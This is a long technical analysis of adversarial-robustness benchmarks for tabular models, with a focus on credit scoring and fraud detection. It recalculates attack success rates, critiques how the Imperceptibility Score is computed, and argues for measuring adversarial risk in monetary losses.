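Practical attacks vary widely in how many queries they make and which model outputs they need. Square Attack makes random changes and uses the model's scores to judge them, and AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image. An outsider running MOEVA would need a query for each of its 10,000 trial rows. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports success rates above 90%, with few queries per row, for an attack on tabular models that uses only their decisions.

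Choosing a target affects queries much as it affects gradients. With two classes it makes no difference, since P needs an approved application to start from either way. With four grades, trying every wrong grade on the Adult columns would take up to 3,180 queries instead of 1,060. An attacker who sees only decisions would also need a starting row in each wrong grade, while an untargeted attacker can start from a row in any one of them.

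An attacker with a substitute model can avoid most of these queries. The attacker trains the substitute on similar data, attacks it with ordinary gradients, and submits only the final altered row to the lender. Trying three target grades then takes three times as many gradient computations on the attacker's own computer, but may still need only one query to the lender if the altered row fools both models. If it doesn't, a hybrid attack uses the lender's answers to adjust the row.

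## What two benchmarks count as success and what they found

TabAttackBench and TabularBench both measure how often attacks on models of tabular data work, but their figures mean different things because they define success differently. TabAttackBench, by He and colleagues, was built mainly to compare attacks and counts every wrong prediction. TabularBench, by Simonetto and colleagues, was built mainly to compare models and defences, and counts only errors on the critical class in rows that could exist.

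### The two designs

| | TabAttackBench | TabularBench |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Eleven, from physics, wine, speech, justice and other fields | Five: credit, phishing, botnets, malware and intensive care |
| Models | Logistic regression, multilayer perceptron (MLP), TabTransformer, FT-Transformer | TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG, VIME |
| Training | Standard | Standard and adversarial, with and without synthetic data |
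| Attacks | FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W, with random noise for comparison | CAA |
| Main budget | L-infinity 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD | L2 0.5 |
| Rows attacked | Test rows of both classes | Correctly classified rows of the critical class |
| Infeasible rows | Can count as successes | Count as failures |
| Main measures | Attack success rate and an Imperceptibility Score | Robust accuracy on the critical class |

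The benchmarks share no datasets, and TabTransformer is the only model in both. Neither includes attacks on models built from decision trees, such as XGBoost, although Simonetto and colleagues found that XGBoost separated the classes slightly better than all five of their networks on four of the five tasks.

The rows in eight of TabAttackBench's eleven datasets don't describe people. Higgs and MiniBooNE come from particle physics, two datasets contain wine ratings, phoneme contains speech sounds, and the other three concern electricity, software and housing. Of the remaining three datasets, COMPAS and BreastCancer could plausibly inform a decision about someone, but the task in Adult is only to predict whether a person has a high income. None of the eleven contains loan applications or payments. The German Credit row that He and colleagues use to illustrate the danger comes from outside the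 benchmark. They list fraud detection, cybersecurity and medical diagnostics as areas to add later.

Physics data is good for comparing the strength of attack algorithms, but less suited to supporting claims about decision systems, because nobody gains when a model misclassifies a particle collision.

TabAttackBench also sets its budgets by how the attacks perform, rather than by how much an applicant could change without being caught. For each combination of attack, model and dataset, He and colleagues looked for the budget at which the success rate stopped rising. They then used the most common value for each attack, which was 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD. In a column of ages from 20 to 80, a budget of 0.3 would let an attacker change someone's age by up to 18 years. The paper describes DeepFool and C&W as unbounded, but its results list a budget of 1 for both.

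### Errors that were there before the attack

TabAttackBench defines an adversarial example as an altered version of a correctly classified row. Its formula for the success rate has no such condition:

success rate = (rows for which some x̃ in Δ(x) has f(x̃) ≠ y) / (all rows)

Each row's perturbation set includes the unaltered row, so a row the model already misclassifies meets the success condition without any attack.

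The results on jm1, the software dataset, suggest that the published figures do include these rows. Logistic regression has a clean accuracy of 80.75% on jm1, so it gets 19.25% of rows wrong. C&W and random noise both have a success rate of exactly 19.25%, and the average L2 distance for C&W is 0.0000. C&W seems to have changed practically nothing, and its reported successes seem to be the model's existing mistakes.

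In their preprint, He and colleagues also list a budget of zero as a baseline for the accuracy of the unattacked model. At that budget, a success rate calculated with the formula would equal the clean error, which is 36.3% for logistic regression on Higgs.

TabularBench has the stricter rule. Simonetto and colleagues attack only rows that the model classifies correctly, and they count an attack as failed if it produces an infeasible row. On the *Attacks* page of TabularBench's developer documentation, the maintainers recommend that anyone adding an attack use ObjectiveCalculator, a component that measures success together with constraint satisfaction.

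These rules can reverse a comparison. Models A and B from the earlier example each misclassify 160 of 1,000 applicants before the attack, which then flips 364 further rows under A and 168 under B. If the original errors stay wrong and all the altered rows are feasible, the results are:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| TabAttackBench's formula: wrong predictions out of 1,000 | 52.4% | 32.8% |
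| Flipped rows out of the 840 originally correct | 43.3% | 20.0% |
| TabularBench's robust accuracy: defaulters still caught out of 200 | 63.0% | 14.0% |

B looks better by TabAttackBench's formula and A looks better by TabularBench's robust accuracy.

### Recalculating the Adult results

If all the clean errors are in the reported success rate S, one can remove them to find the share of correctly classified rows that the attack flipped. With a clean error of E, this is

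flipped share = (S − E) / (1 − E)

The MLP gets about 1,083 of Adult's 6,513 test rows wrong, a clean error of 16.6%. After FGSM, it gets about 1,944 wrong, which is the reported success rate of 29.9%. The attack therefore caused errors on about 861, or 15.9%, of the 5,430 rows that the model had classified correctly.

The same calculation for all four models, at the benchmark's standard budgets, gives:

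| Model | Clean error | FGSM, reported | FGSM, recalculated | DeepFool, reported | DeepFool, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 16.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| MLP | 16.6% | 29.9% | 15.9% | 41.4% | 29.7% |
| TabTransformer | 16.7% | 43.1% | 31.6% | 57.7% | 49.1% |
| FT-Transformer | 20.1% | 89.7% | 87.1% | 97.5% | 96.9% |

The correction matters most when few attacks succeed. It cuts the MLP's figure for FGSM almost in half and barely changes the results for FT-Transformer.

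The recalculated figures are too low if an attack corrects some of the model's mistakes. That should be rare with FGSM, which pushes each prediction further from the true class. It may be more common with DeepFool, because He and colleagues define its aim as changing the model's original prediction, and changing a wrong prediction in a two-class model makes it right. On the housing data, DeepFool's success rate against FT-Transformer is 84.66%, exactly the model's clean accuracy. This would happen if DeepFool had reversed every prediction, right or wrong. The match could be a coincidence, and DeepFool can't have done this to every model, since its success rate is close to 100% for many models with much lower clean accuracy.

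One of the MLP's results on Adult remains puzzling. C&W has a success rate of 24.1% at an average distance of 0.0000. Clean errors can account for at most 16.6 percentage points of this, which leaves 7.5 points, or nearly 500 rows. Unchanged rows should keep the same predictions. An average that rounds to zero allows tiny changes, but these could flip only rows that were almost exactly on the threshold, and 500 is a lot of rows to be that close.

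The figures for how many columns C&W changed seem to conflict. The full results table lists 99.75% for the MLP on Adult, while the discussion gives a usual range of 0% to 2% for the datasets with categorical columns. One figure may include minute changes that the other ignores.

### Blended categories and blocked gradients

FGSM succeeded on almost every row against logistic regression but on far fewer against the MLP, even though the two models are equally accurate. FGSM also changed very different columns in the two cases, so the gap in success rates doesn't by itself show that the MLP is much more robust.

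Against logistic regression, FGSM changed about 45 of the 105 columns (43%). Only six columns in the encoded Adult data are numerical, so on average at least 39 of the changed columns belonged to one-hot categories. Each could move by at most 0.3, which is too little to switch from one category to another, so these rows must contain impossible mixtures of categories. Under TabularBench's rules, nearly all of these successes would count as failures. He and colleagues write that changes to categories should be valid substitutions, but FGSM as they describe it has no step to ensure this.

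Against the MLP, FGSM changed only about five columns, nearly all of them numerical. The resulting rows avoid blended categories but can still be inconsistent. For example, the Adult dataset records education both as a category and as a number, so an attack that changes only the number produces a row whose two education entries don't match.

He and colleagues explain the preference for numerical columns by noting that changing a category requires changing at least two columns. That makes sense for DeepFool and C&W, which are designed to keep the total change small. But FGSM has no penalty for changing more columns and changes every column whose gradient isn't zero, so something presumably kept the gradients from reaching the MLP's category columns. If so, the attacker could change 105 columns against logistic regression but only six against the MLP, and the success rates are weak evidence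 of which model is more robust.

The results for PGD fit this explanation. It changed about half of the columns when attacking the MLP, but its success rate was 29.1%, slightly lower than FGSM's. He and colleagues attribute PGD's ability to change categories to its projection step, but BIM also has a projection step and did not change them. PGD differs from BIM in its random starting point, which would scatter small changes across the category columns whether or not they helped the attack.

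### How the Imperceptibility Score hides large changes

TabAttackBench also measures how noticeable the altered rows are, using an Imperceptibility Score that is lower for subtler attacks. The score combines the average L2 distance and sensitivity, both discussed earlier, with the share of columns changed and the share of altered rows that are outliers.

He et al. rescale distance and sensitivity to run from 0 to 1, like the other two measures. The highest average in the results becomes 1, so an attack's score depends partly on the most extreme attack in the comparison.

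The outlier rate should be compared with the rate among the original rows. On Adult, 16% of rows count as outliers after C&W attacked the MLP, but C&W hardly moved them, so about 16% were probably outliers before the attack. The journal version defines an outlier by its distance from the centre of the data, but its formula for the outlier rate implies distance from the original row. The Adult result suggests that the published rates follow the definition.

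The score is a harmonic mean, which the journal version gives as

score = 4 / (1/distance + 1/columns + 1/outliers + 1/sensitivity)

In a harmonic mean, the smallest component has the most influence. The results for the MLP on Adult show what this does:

| | FGSM | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, rescaled | 0.323 | 0.368 |
| Share of columns changed | 0.050 | 0.523 |
| Outlier rate | 0.727 | 0.230 |
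| Sensitivity, rescaled | 0.967 | 0.074 |
| Published score | 0.0396 | 0.0450 |
| Ordinary average of the four | 0.517 | 0.299 |

FGSM has a better published score than noise, even though 73% of its altered rows are outliers, compared with 23% for noise, and its sensitivity is close to the maximum. It scores better because it changed few columns, and that one low value contributes 20.2 of the 25.7 in the denominator. An ordinary average would rank noise ahead of FGSM.

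In their preprint, He and colleagues say they chose a harmonic mean so that a deficiency in any one property would noticeably affect the result. That works when high values are good, because one low value sharply lowers the score. Here low values are good, so one good property can hide three bad ones. Subtracting each component from 1 before taking the harmonic mean would fix this. Higher scores would then mean subtler changes, with FGSM scoring 0.11 and noise 0.66.

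The published scores are also about a quarter of what the formula gives. For FGSM, the formula gives 4 / 25.7 = 0.156, but the published score is 0.0396. Using a numerator of 1 instead of 4 and adding 0.001 to each component reproduces the published scores for both FGSM and noise. The 0.001 presumably prevents division by zero when an attack changes nothing. The missing factor of four may come from the preprint, which weighted each component by 0.25. Those weights add up to 1, which would explain the numerator if the calculation left them out of the denominator.

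Dividing every score by four doesn't change the ranking, but it does affect which attacks fall below the cut-off. He and colleagues call an attack imperceptible if it scores below 0.181, which they describe as the lowest score for random noise. In the table, noise scores as low as 0.0436, or 0.174 after multiplying by four. The preprint used the same cut-off but rescaled the components differently, so the cut-off may be left over from there. The highest published score for any attack across Adult, COMPAS, Electricity, Higgs, house_16H and jm1 is 0.179, so applying the cut-off directly to the published scores would make every attack count as imperceptible, including random noise.

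### Which attacks did best

He et al. conclude that the L-infinity attacks (FGSM, BIM and PGD) succeed more often, while the L2 attacks (DeepFool and C&W) make smaller changes. The claim about smaller changes is well supported. On Adult, FGSM moved rows by an average L2 distance of 0.63 to 1.96, depending on the model, compared with 0.30 to 0.41 for DeepFool. On COMPAS, every L-infinity attack turned nearly all rows into outliers, while DeepFool did so for 24% to 51%.

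C&W often did little better than noise on Adult and COMPAS, but DeepFool did well at the standard budgets. Across the same six datasets and four models, DeepFool had a higher success rate than FGSM in 15 of the 24 combinations and the same rate in four more, with a smaller average L2 distance every time.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from comparing attacks at the same value of ε. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 lets every column move by 0.3. With Adult's 105 columns, that allows an L2 distance of up to √105 × 0.3, or about 3.1, which is about ten times what an L2 budget of 0.3 allows. He and colleagues suggest that L-infinity attacks do well because they can alter critical features directly, but the much larger perturbation set would also help.

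They do rank DeepFool as the best attack overall, because it combines high success rates with small changes. Its success rate falls as the average distance rises, with a correlation of −0.54, which they take as a sign of efficiency. Any attack that stops at the boundary would probably show a similar pattern. If a model's rows lie close to its threshold, DeepFool can flip most of them with small changes. If they lie further away, it needs larger changes and may fail more often. The correlation could therefore reflect how far rows lie from each model's threshold more than how efficient DeepFool is.

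It is less clear which models are most robust. He et al. find that the two transformers withstand attacks better than logistic regression and the MLP, especially on Adult. At the standard budget of 0.3, their table supports this only for the comparison with logistic regression. FGSM succeeded on 29.9% of Adult rows against the MLP, 43.1% against TabTransformer and 89.7% against FT-Transformer. On COMPAS, the figures were 84.1%, 98.2% and 99.9%, respectively. The order may be different at smaller budgets.

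### Adversarial training on credit data

On the credit data, TabularBench's robust accuracy is the share of defaulters that a model still catches under attack. The following results from 2024 compare standard training with adversarial training, both without synthetic data:

| Model | Standard: no attack | Standard: under attack | Adversarial: no attack | Adversarial: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
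| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With standard training, the five models catch similar shares of defaulters before the attack, but STG is the only one that still catches many afterwards. A lender who compared the models only on ordinary applications could not detect this difference.

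Adversarial training helps TabTransformer a lot. The attack flips the decision for 89% of the defaulters that the standard model had caught, but only 5% after adversarial training. On this dataset, however, adversarial training lowers STG's robust accuracy from 53.6% to 12.1%, although Simonetto and colleagues write that it improves robust accuracy in all cases. The retrained STG approves most defaulters even without an attack, so the attack has few correct decisions left to flip. Adversarial training also leaves TabNet approving everyone.

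TabTransformer's improvement has a cost that robust accuracy leaves out. Its overall accuracy on unaltered applications fell from 63.3% to 59.0%. About 20% of the borrowers in the data default, so one can work out what this means for 1,000 applicants, supposing that every defaulter attacks:

| Out of 1,000 applicants | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters caught under attack, out of 201 | 16 | 141 |
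| Repayers refused, out of 799 | about 306 | about 357 |

With adversarial training, the model catches 125 more defaulters under attack but also refuses about 51 more people who would have repaid. Without an attack, it still refuses about 51 more of these people but catches only about nine more defaulters.

### Synthetic data and stricter models

Simonetto and colleagues also trained each model on a mixture of real and synthetic rows. The synthetic rows came from five generative models and from Cutmix, a simple method that swaps half the features between two rows of the same class. In 16 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, at least one kind of synthetic data improved on adversarial training alone. Cutmix was the best in seven of the 20.

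Some of these gains come from stricter models, as in the extreme case of the model that refuses everyone. VIME on the credit data shows the difference. All three versions below use adversarial training, and CTGAN and TVAE are two of the generators:

| Training data | Defaulters caught, no attack | Defaulters caught, under attack | Repayers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real loans only | 65.5% | 10.4% | 35% |
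| Real loans and CTGAN | 78.9% | 76.8% | 53% |
| Real loans and TVAE | 67.8% | 66.1% | 39% |

The CTGAN version has the highest robust accuracy, but it refuses more than half of the people who would have repaid. The TVAE version refuses far fewer of these people, but catches about ten percentage points fewer defaulters under attack. It is only slightly stricter than the version without synthetic data, so most of its gain in robustness must come from something other than refusing more applicants. Many lenders would probably prefer it, although it ranks second in robust accuracy.

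TabularBench's public leaderboard does rank models this way. In June 2024, the first entry for STG on the botnet data was a version with adversarial training and synthetic data from TVAE. It caught 98.3% of botnet connections under attack, but its overall accuracy was 43.6% and its precision was 1.3%, so it raised about 79 alarms for every real botnet connection. Ordinary STG, trained without either, was a few places lower with a robust accuracy of 95.3%, but its precision was 98.2%, so nearly all of its alarms were real. The leaderboard shows accuracy and precision in the same row, so a careful reader can spot the problem.

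### Results on the other tasks

On the intensive-care data, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 5.3% to 58.4% for TabNet and from 45.9% to 65.1% for TabTransformer. TabNet's figure overstates its improvement, since the retrained model predicts death for most patients and has an overall accuracy of 10.4%. STG again got worse, falling from 63.8% to 45.2%.

Across all versions of each model, performance before the attack was a poor predictor of robustness under standard training. The correlation was 0.15 for credit, 0.19 for phishing, 0.22 for botnets and 0.03 for intensive care. With adversarial training it was at least 0.70 on all four, partly because accuracy under attack is almost the same as accuracy without one when hardly any attacks succeed.

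The five networks with standard training kept robust accuracy between 93% and 97% on the malware data. Simonetto and colleagues describe these models as completely robust, but also say the dataset is hard to attack because it has 24,222 features, most of which are involved in every constraint. The models may be robust, or CAA may have stopped too early to find the changes that would fool them, as it did with RLN on the botnet data.

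Robustness also depends on the attack budget. On the phishing data, the best TabNet with adversarial training and synthetic data still caught more than 40% of phishing addresses when the L2 budget rose from 0.5 to 5. TabNet with adversarial training alone had the highest robust accuracy of the five architectures at a budget of 0.5, but it caught no phishing addresses at 5.

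## From error rates to losses

In learning theory, a model's risk is its average loss over the rows it receives, where the loss measures how bad each prediction is. Risk managers use the word for a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. An untargeted error rate is a risk in the first sense. Estimating risk in the second sense also requires knowing how much harm each error would do and who would have a reason to cause it.

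### A loss of one per error

Lenders already have a formula for the second sense. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, gives it as

expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost × amount owed

Suppose P wants to borrow 20,000 and the lender would recover half of that after a default. The toy scorer gives P a 57% chance of defaulting, so the expected loss is 0.57 × 0.5 × 20,000, or 5,700.

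The learning-theory version is more general. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, start from the ordinary risk of a model and then replace each row with the worst version in its perturbation set:

risk = E[ loss(f(x), y) ]

adversarial risk = E[ max over x̃ in Δ(x) of loss(f(x̃), y) ]

E is the average over the rows that arrive. Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that researchers have not agreed on a single definition of adversarial risk, but the definitions the paper compares differ mainly in mathematical details, such as which strategies the attacker may use.

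If the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, the maximum loss is 1 for every row that has at least one misclassified version. The adversarial risk is therefore the share of all rows that an attacker can get misclassified, which is the untargeted error rate over all rows. In the earlier credit example, this is 52.4% for model A and 32.8% for model B.

The formula assumes a search that finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. A real attack can miss some, so Uesato and colleagues describe the rate it measures as biased downwards. With stronger attacks, they cut the accuracy of one defended image classifier from 75% to 0%.

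Adversarial risk was proposed for systems in which a single catastrophic failure would be unacceptable. A single default is not usually catastrophic for a lender, which expects some defaults and can absorb them. The lender therefore needs to know how many defaults there will be and how large they will be.

### What the choice assumes

A loss of one per error makes all errors equally costly. A lender can change this by using its own cost for each type of error, but taking the maximum still means assuming that every row is attacked and that each attacker does whatever is worst for the lender, regardless of what the attacker would gain.

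The attacker's objective can also include a penalty for making changes. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025), the attacker maximises the model's risk minus this penalty. The usual budget is a special case in which the penalty is zero up to ε and infinite beyond it. This fits a loan applicant poorly. With a budget of 0.05, P could invent income up to the limit without penalty but couldn't invent any more.

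Counting every error as an equal loss matters even for a model that makes no mistakes on unaltered rows. Pydi and Jog observe that the adversarial risk can be zero only if the classes are at least 2ε apart. P and Q are 0.1 apart in L-infinity distance, so an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can change either row into one with an income of 0.45 and a debt of 0.45. If a model approves this row, the attacker can get P approved, who would default; if it refuses the row, the attacker can get Q refused, who would repay. Every model must therefore get one of the two wrong under attack, and with a loss of one per error it doesn't matter which. A lender that loses far more from a default than from a missed customer would rather refuse Q.

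### Attackers who count the cost

Kireev and colleagues replace distance with money. They write c(x, x̃) for what it costs the attacker to turn x into x̃, and describe two attackers. One has a spending limit, ε, now in dollars, and attacks if some feasible x̃ satisfies

f(x̃) ≠ y and c(x, x̃) ≤ ε

The other wants a profit of at least τ. If g(x) is the gain from a successful attack, this attacker needs

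f(x̃) ≠ y and g(x) − c(x, x̃) ≥ τ

The second condition is the same as c(x, x̃) ≤ g(x) − τ, so the profit-seeker has a separate budget for each row. Suppose a fraudster can get two payments past a detector, but only by using a different type of card, which costs $20:

| Attacker | $15 payment | $2,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit of $10 | No attack | No attack |
| Spending limit of $30 | Attacks and loses $5 | Attacks and gains $1,980 |
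| Attacks only if it pays (τ = 0) | No attack | Attacks and gains $1,980 |

An untargeted test with a large enough budget would count two successes.

Kireev and colleagues search for affordable changes in a graph that links each feasible row to the rows that differ from it in one feature. Their attack, Universal Greedy, repeatedly makes the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. It needs only the model's scores, so it also works on decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

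For P, suppose that inventing 0.01 of income costs $20 in forged payslips and that paying off 0.01 of debt costs $100. P needs to raise the score by 0.30. Each dollar spent on inventing income raises the score by 0.0015, compared with 0.0004 for paying off debt, so the greedy attack makes the cheapest change, raising income by 0.1 for $200. DeepFool makes the smallest change by L2 distance, but it moves debt more than income and would cost P about $552.

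The greedy method usually finds an attack that costs no more than necessary. Against TabNet on card payments, its changes cost 3% more on average than the cheapest ones that an exhaustive search found. Across all the models, the average was 80% more because a few attacks cost over 100 times as much as necessary, but the median attack cost no more than the cheapest.

### Three datasets with prices

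Kireev and colleagues set the prices by hand, partly from what criminals charged online at the time. The last two columns give the accuracy of an undefended model and of one that ignores every feature an attacker could change:

| Dataset | Attacker's gain | Examples of costs | Accuracy | Without alterable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot: 3,400 accounts, human or bot | Number of followers | $0.025 for likes per tweet | 77.5% | 77.3% |
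| IEEECIS: about 600,000 card payments | Amount of the payment | $0.10 for device type, $0.20 for email domain, $20 for card type | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| HomeCredit: 300,000 home-loan applicants | Amount of the loan | $10 for a phone number, $100 for car ownership, $1,000 for education | 68.0% | 55.6% |

The price of a given improvement can depend on the starting point. In HomeCredit, an applicant can improve an outside credit score by paying to share the account of someone with a perfect score. Each deal costs $10,000 and halves the distance to a perfect score, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95.

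The attack results show how much a count of successes can overstate what a profit-seeker would do. These are averages over logistic regression, decision trees (XGBoost) and TabNet:

| Dataset | Attack succeeds at any cost | Attack succeeds without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 87.0% | 21.6% |
| IEEECIS | 68.2% | 56.2% |

Most of the possible attacks on the bot detector would cost more than they brought in, but this result depends heavily on the assumed gain. Subtracting costs in dollars from a number of followers in effect values each follower at one dollar, and at a higher value more attacks would be profitable.

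On card payments, the average successful attack on TabNet made a profit of $125. On HomeCredit, the average was between $400,000 and $600,000, depending on the model. These home-loan profits are probably too high, because they count the whole loan as gain, as if the borrower repaid none of it. They also don't measure the lender's loss, since a lender may recover part of a bad loan.

### Defending the rows worth attacking

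Kireev and colleagues defend their models with adversarial training. Universal Greedy is too slow for this because it needs thousands of model evaluations per row, so they use a version of PGD that lets categorical features take fractional values during training. If the total cost of the changes to a row exceeds the budget, the method moves the row back within it. Increasing a number can cost a different amount from decreasing it.

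Training gives every row the same budget when the attacker has a spending limit. When the attacker seeks profit instead, each row's budget is its gain minus the required profit, so training concentrates on large payments and large loans.

Training with the same budget for every row protected against attackers who spent no more than the defender had assumed. On HomeCredit, it did little against profit-seekers, who made more against a model trained with a $4,000 limit than against an undefended one. Training with a separate budget for each row protected better against profit-seekers at the same accuracy, and about as well against attackers with a spending limit. On HomeCredit, training against attackers who wanted at least $1 million in profit cut the success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy.

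Deleting every alterable feature from the bot detector made these attacks impossible and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so Kireev and colleagues didn't train a defence for it. Doing the same on HomeCredit would leave a model barely better than guessing.

Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a system that resists attacks at those costs also resists the same attacks at higher costs. But the defender must still estimate how much the attacker can spend or gain, and they list this among the main limitations of their method. Cautious estimates can also reduce accuracy. On card payments, training against a $30 spending limit lowered accuracy so much that deleting the features an attacker could alter would have been better.

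Ben-Tov and colleagues calculate the attacker's effort from the number of features changed and the size of each change relative to that feature's spread, which avoids setting prices by hand. This method works on any table, but a tester can't use it to determine whether an attack would be profitable.

### Pricing errors by class

A simpler approach leaves the attacker's finances aside and prices only the errors. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, use a cost matrix, in which C(j, k) is the harm to the model's owner when an attacker gets a row of class j classified as class k. Entries can be zero for errors that nobody cares about. Their robust cost is

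robust cost = (sum of C(y, k) over all rows and all wrong classes k that the tester cannot rule out) / (number of rows whose class has a nonzero cost)

The measure excludes a class only when there is a proof that no attack can produce it, as in certified robustness, so it can overstate risk by including errors that no attack would achieve. With three or more classes, it can also count several errors for one row, although the model can make only one at a time. This doesn't happen for a loan model with two classes, where the matrix gives costs for only two kinds of error.

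Zhang and Evans also trained models to lower this cost. In one experiment with handwritten digits, they imagined a forger altering the numbers on a cheque. Changing a digit to a larger one had a cost equal to the square of the difference, so turning a 1 into a 9 had a cost of 64 and turning a 1 into a 2 had a cost of 1. Other changes had no cost. Their model had a robust cost of 0.947, compared with 2.245 for a model trained to resist all errors equally. The ordinary error rates were nearly the same, at 3.47% for their model and 3.39% for the other.

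When the only error that mattered was misclassifying a 4 as a 9, the share of 4s that remained at risk fell from 10.1% to 1.0%. This suggests that training against every error wastes some of a model's capacity on errors that don't matter.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, a paper that appeared at a conference in 2025, extended the idea to larger models. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common prediction, which makes it possible to prove that small changes have no effect. They tested it on images of skin lesions and set the cost of calling a malignant lesion benign at ten times that of the reverse:

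| Training method | Accuracy | Malignant lesions found | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothMix, all errors equal | 83.1% | 0.8% | 1.66 |
| MACER, all errors equal | 82.7% | 25.0% | 1.41 |
| Margin-CS, errors weighted by cost | 83.2% | 41.3% | 1.17 |

All three models have almost the same accuracy, yet SmoothMix misses nearly every malignant lesion. Even Margin-CS misses more than half of them, so a model can have the best robust cost in a comparison and still not be good enough to use.

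These experiments all used images. Recent work on financial tables has come only partway to measuring losses. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) covers card fraud and loan default and includes XGBoost, which many lenders use. Its primary measure is PR-AUC, which summarises how well a model finds a rare class without raising too many false alarms, and it also counts the feasible rows that an attack flips. On Lending Club loans, the average count was 3.7 when infeasible rows were discarded after the attack and 2,832.3 when the attack itself respected the main constraints and left fixed features unchanged. Neither measure includes the size of the loan or payment, so a flipped $5 payment counts as much as a flipped $5,000 one.

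Baviskar reports that untargeted attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 raised a credit portfolio's expected loss by about 5%. This figure may be misleading if the formula takes its probability of default from the attacked model, because the calculated loss can then move in the wrong direction. Suppose P alters the application until the score is 0.05. The predicted chance of default falls from 57% to 49% and the calculated loss falls from 5,700 to about 4,900, but the lender now makes a loan on which it will lose 10,000. Untargeted attacks also make good borrowers look riskier, which raises the calculated loss even though those borrowers would still repay.

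### Models A and B at a lender's prices

Pricing actual errors avoids this problem. Baviskar's formula for the cost of a set of decisions multiplies the number of each kind of error by its price and adds the results. Suppose that refusing a repayer costs the lender 1,000 in lost profit and that approving a defaulter costs 10,000. With the numbers of flipped rows from the earlier example, the attacks cost:

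| Rows attacked | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Only defaulters | 14 × 10,000 = 140,000 | 112 × 10,000 = 1,120,000 |
| Every row | 350 × 1,000 + 14 × 10,000 = 490,000 | 56 × 1,000 + 112 × 10,000 = 1,176,000 |

B has less than half of A's untargeted success rate but loses eight times as much as A if only defaulters attack. It still loses more than twice as much if every row is attacked, which is the case the untargeted rate is supposed to describe.

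How far apart do the prices have to be for this to happen? If refusing a repayer costs r and approving a defaulter costs d, B loses less than A when every row is attacked if

56r + 112d < 350r + 14d

This simplifies to 98d < 294r, or d < 3r. The untargeted ranking therefore holds only if approving a defaulter costs less than three times as much as refusing a repayer. If refusing a repayer costs 1,000 and approving a defaulter costs 3,000, both models lose 392,000. If only defaulters attack, model A loses less whatever the two errors cost.

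The figures above are for the attacks alone. Each model also refuses 100 repayers and approves 60 defaulters without any attack, which costs another 700,000. Adding this and dividing by the 1,000 applicants gives the adversarial risk in money:

| Loss used in the formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per error | 0.524 | 0.328 |
| Lender's prices | 1,190 | 1,876 |

The formula, the models and the attacks are the same in both rows, and only the prices differ.

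Measuring losses in money also lets the lender compare lending with not lending at all. Refusing all 1,000 applicants would cost 800,000 in lost profit. If every defaulter attacked, A would cost 840,000 in total and B 1,820,000, so the lender would lose less by refusing everyone. The lender could not learn this from the success rate alone, which at 10% among defaulters sounds tolerable.

A lender with these costs should probably change its cut-off too. If an applicant's chance of default is p, approval has an expected cost of 10,000p and refusal has an expected cost of 1,000(1 − p). Approval is cheaper only when p is below 1/11, or about 9%, but the toy scorer approves applicants whose chance of default is as high as 50%. A stricter cut-off would change which rows an attacker can flip, so the tester would have to run the attacks again.

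### When a plain count is enough

People who prefer the plain error rate can object that all these costs are debatable. The lender may put the cost of refusing a repayer at 1,000, but the applicant might put it much higher. If the total harm came to more than 3,333, with a default still at 10,000, B would be the better model when every row is attacked. Lenders may also keep their losses private, and attackers don't publish their gains. The price of a stolen card or a new SIM could also change by next year, while a count of flipped rows would stay the same.

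This is a good reason for a public benchmark not to build one lender's prices into its results. It is a weaker reason for pooling the errors, because pooling also sets a price ratio, of one to one. A lender can reject that ratio without knowing its exact costs. To choose between A and B, it only needs to know whether a default costs more or less than three times as much as a lost customer.

Sometimes the prices assigned to errors don't matter. A third model whose decisions flipped for 5% of repayers and 5% of defaulters would beat both A and B at any prices, provided it made no more errors than they did before the attack. If a thorough search flips almost nothing in either class, prices matter little unless a single error could be ruinous. Counting errors is also enough when comparing two attack algorithms on the same model, as He and colleagues do, to see which finds more.

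In other cases, testers can keep most of the advantages of a plain count by publishing one for each class. A lender and a consumer group could each calculate losses from the counts of 350 and 14 for A, and 56 and 112 for B, using the loss it assigns to an error in each class. To assess a profit-seeking attacker, the tester would also have to record which features each successful attack changed and how much money was at stake in that row.

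## What benchmark results say about systems in use

The tester who attacked models A and B had a copy of each and could try as many changes as the attack needed. A loan applicant has neither advantage. If a model like the lender's fails such a test, the lender still has to find out whether its own model has the same weakness, whether an outsider could find a row that exploits it, whether that row would pass the lender's other checks, and whether anyone would try. The test may also have missed attacks that would work.

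### Trees and foundation models

Many lenders use models built from decision trees, but neither benchmark includes attacks on them. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and random forests and XGBoost each combine many trees. A tiny change to a feature usually leaves every test result the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide attacks such as FGSM and PGD.

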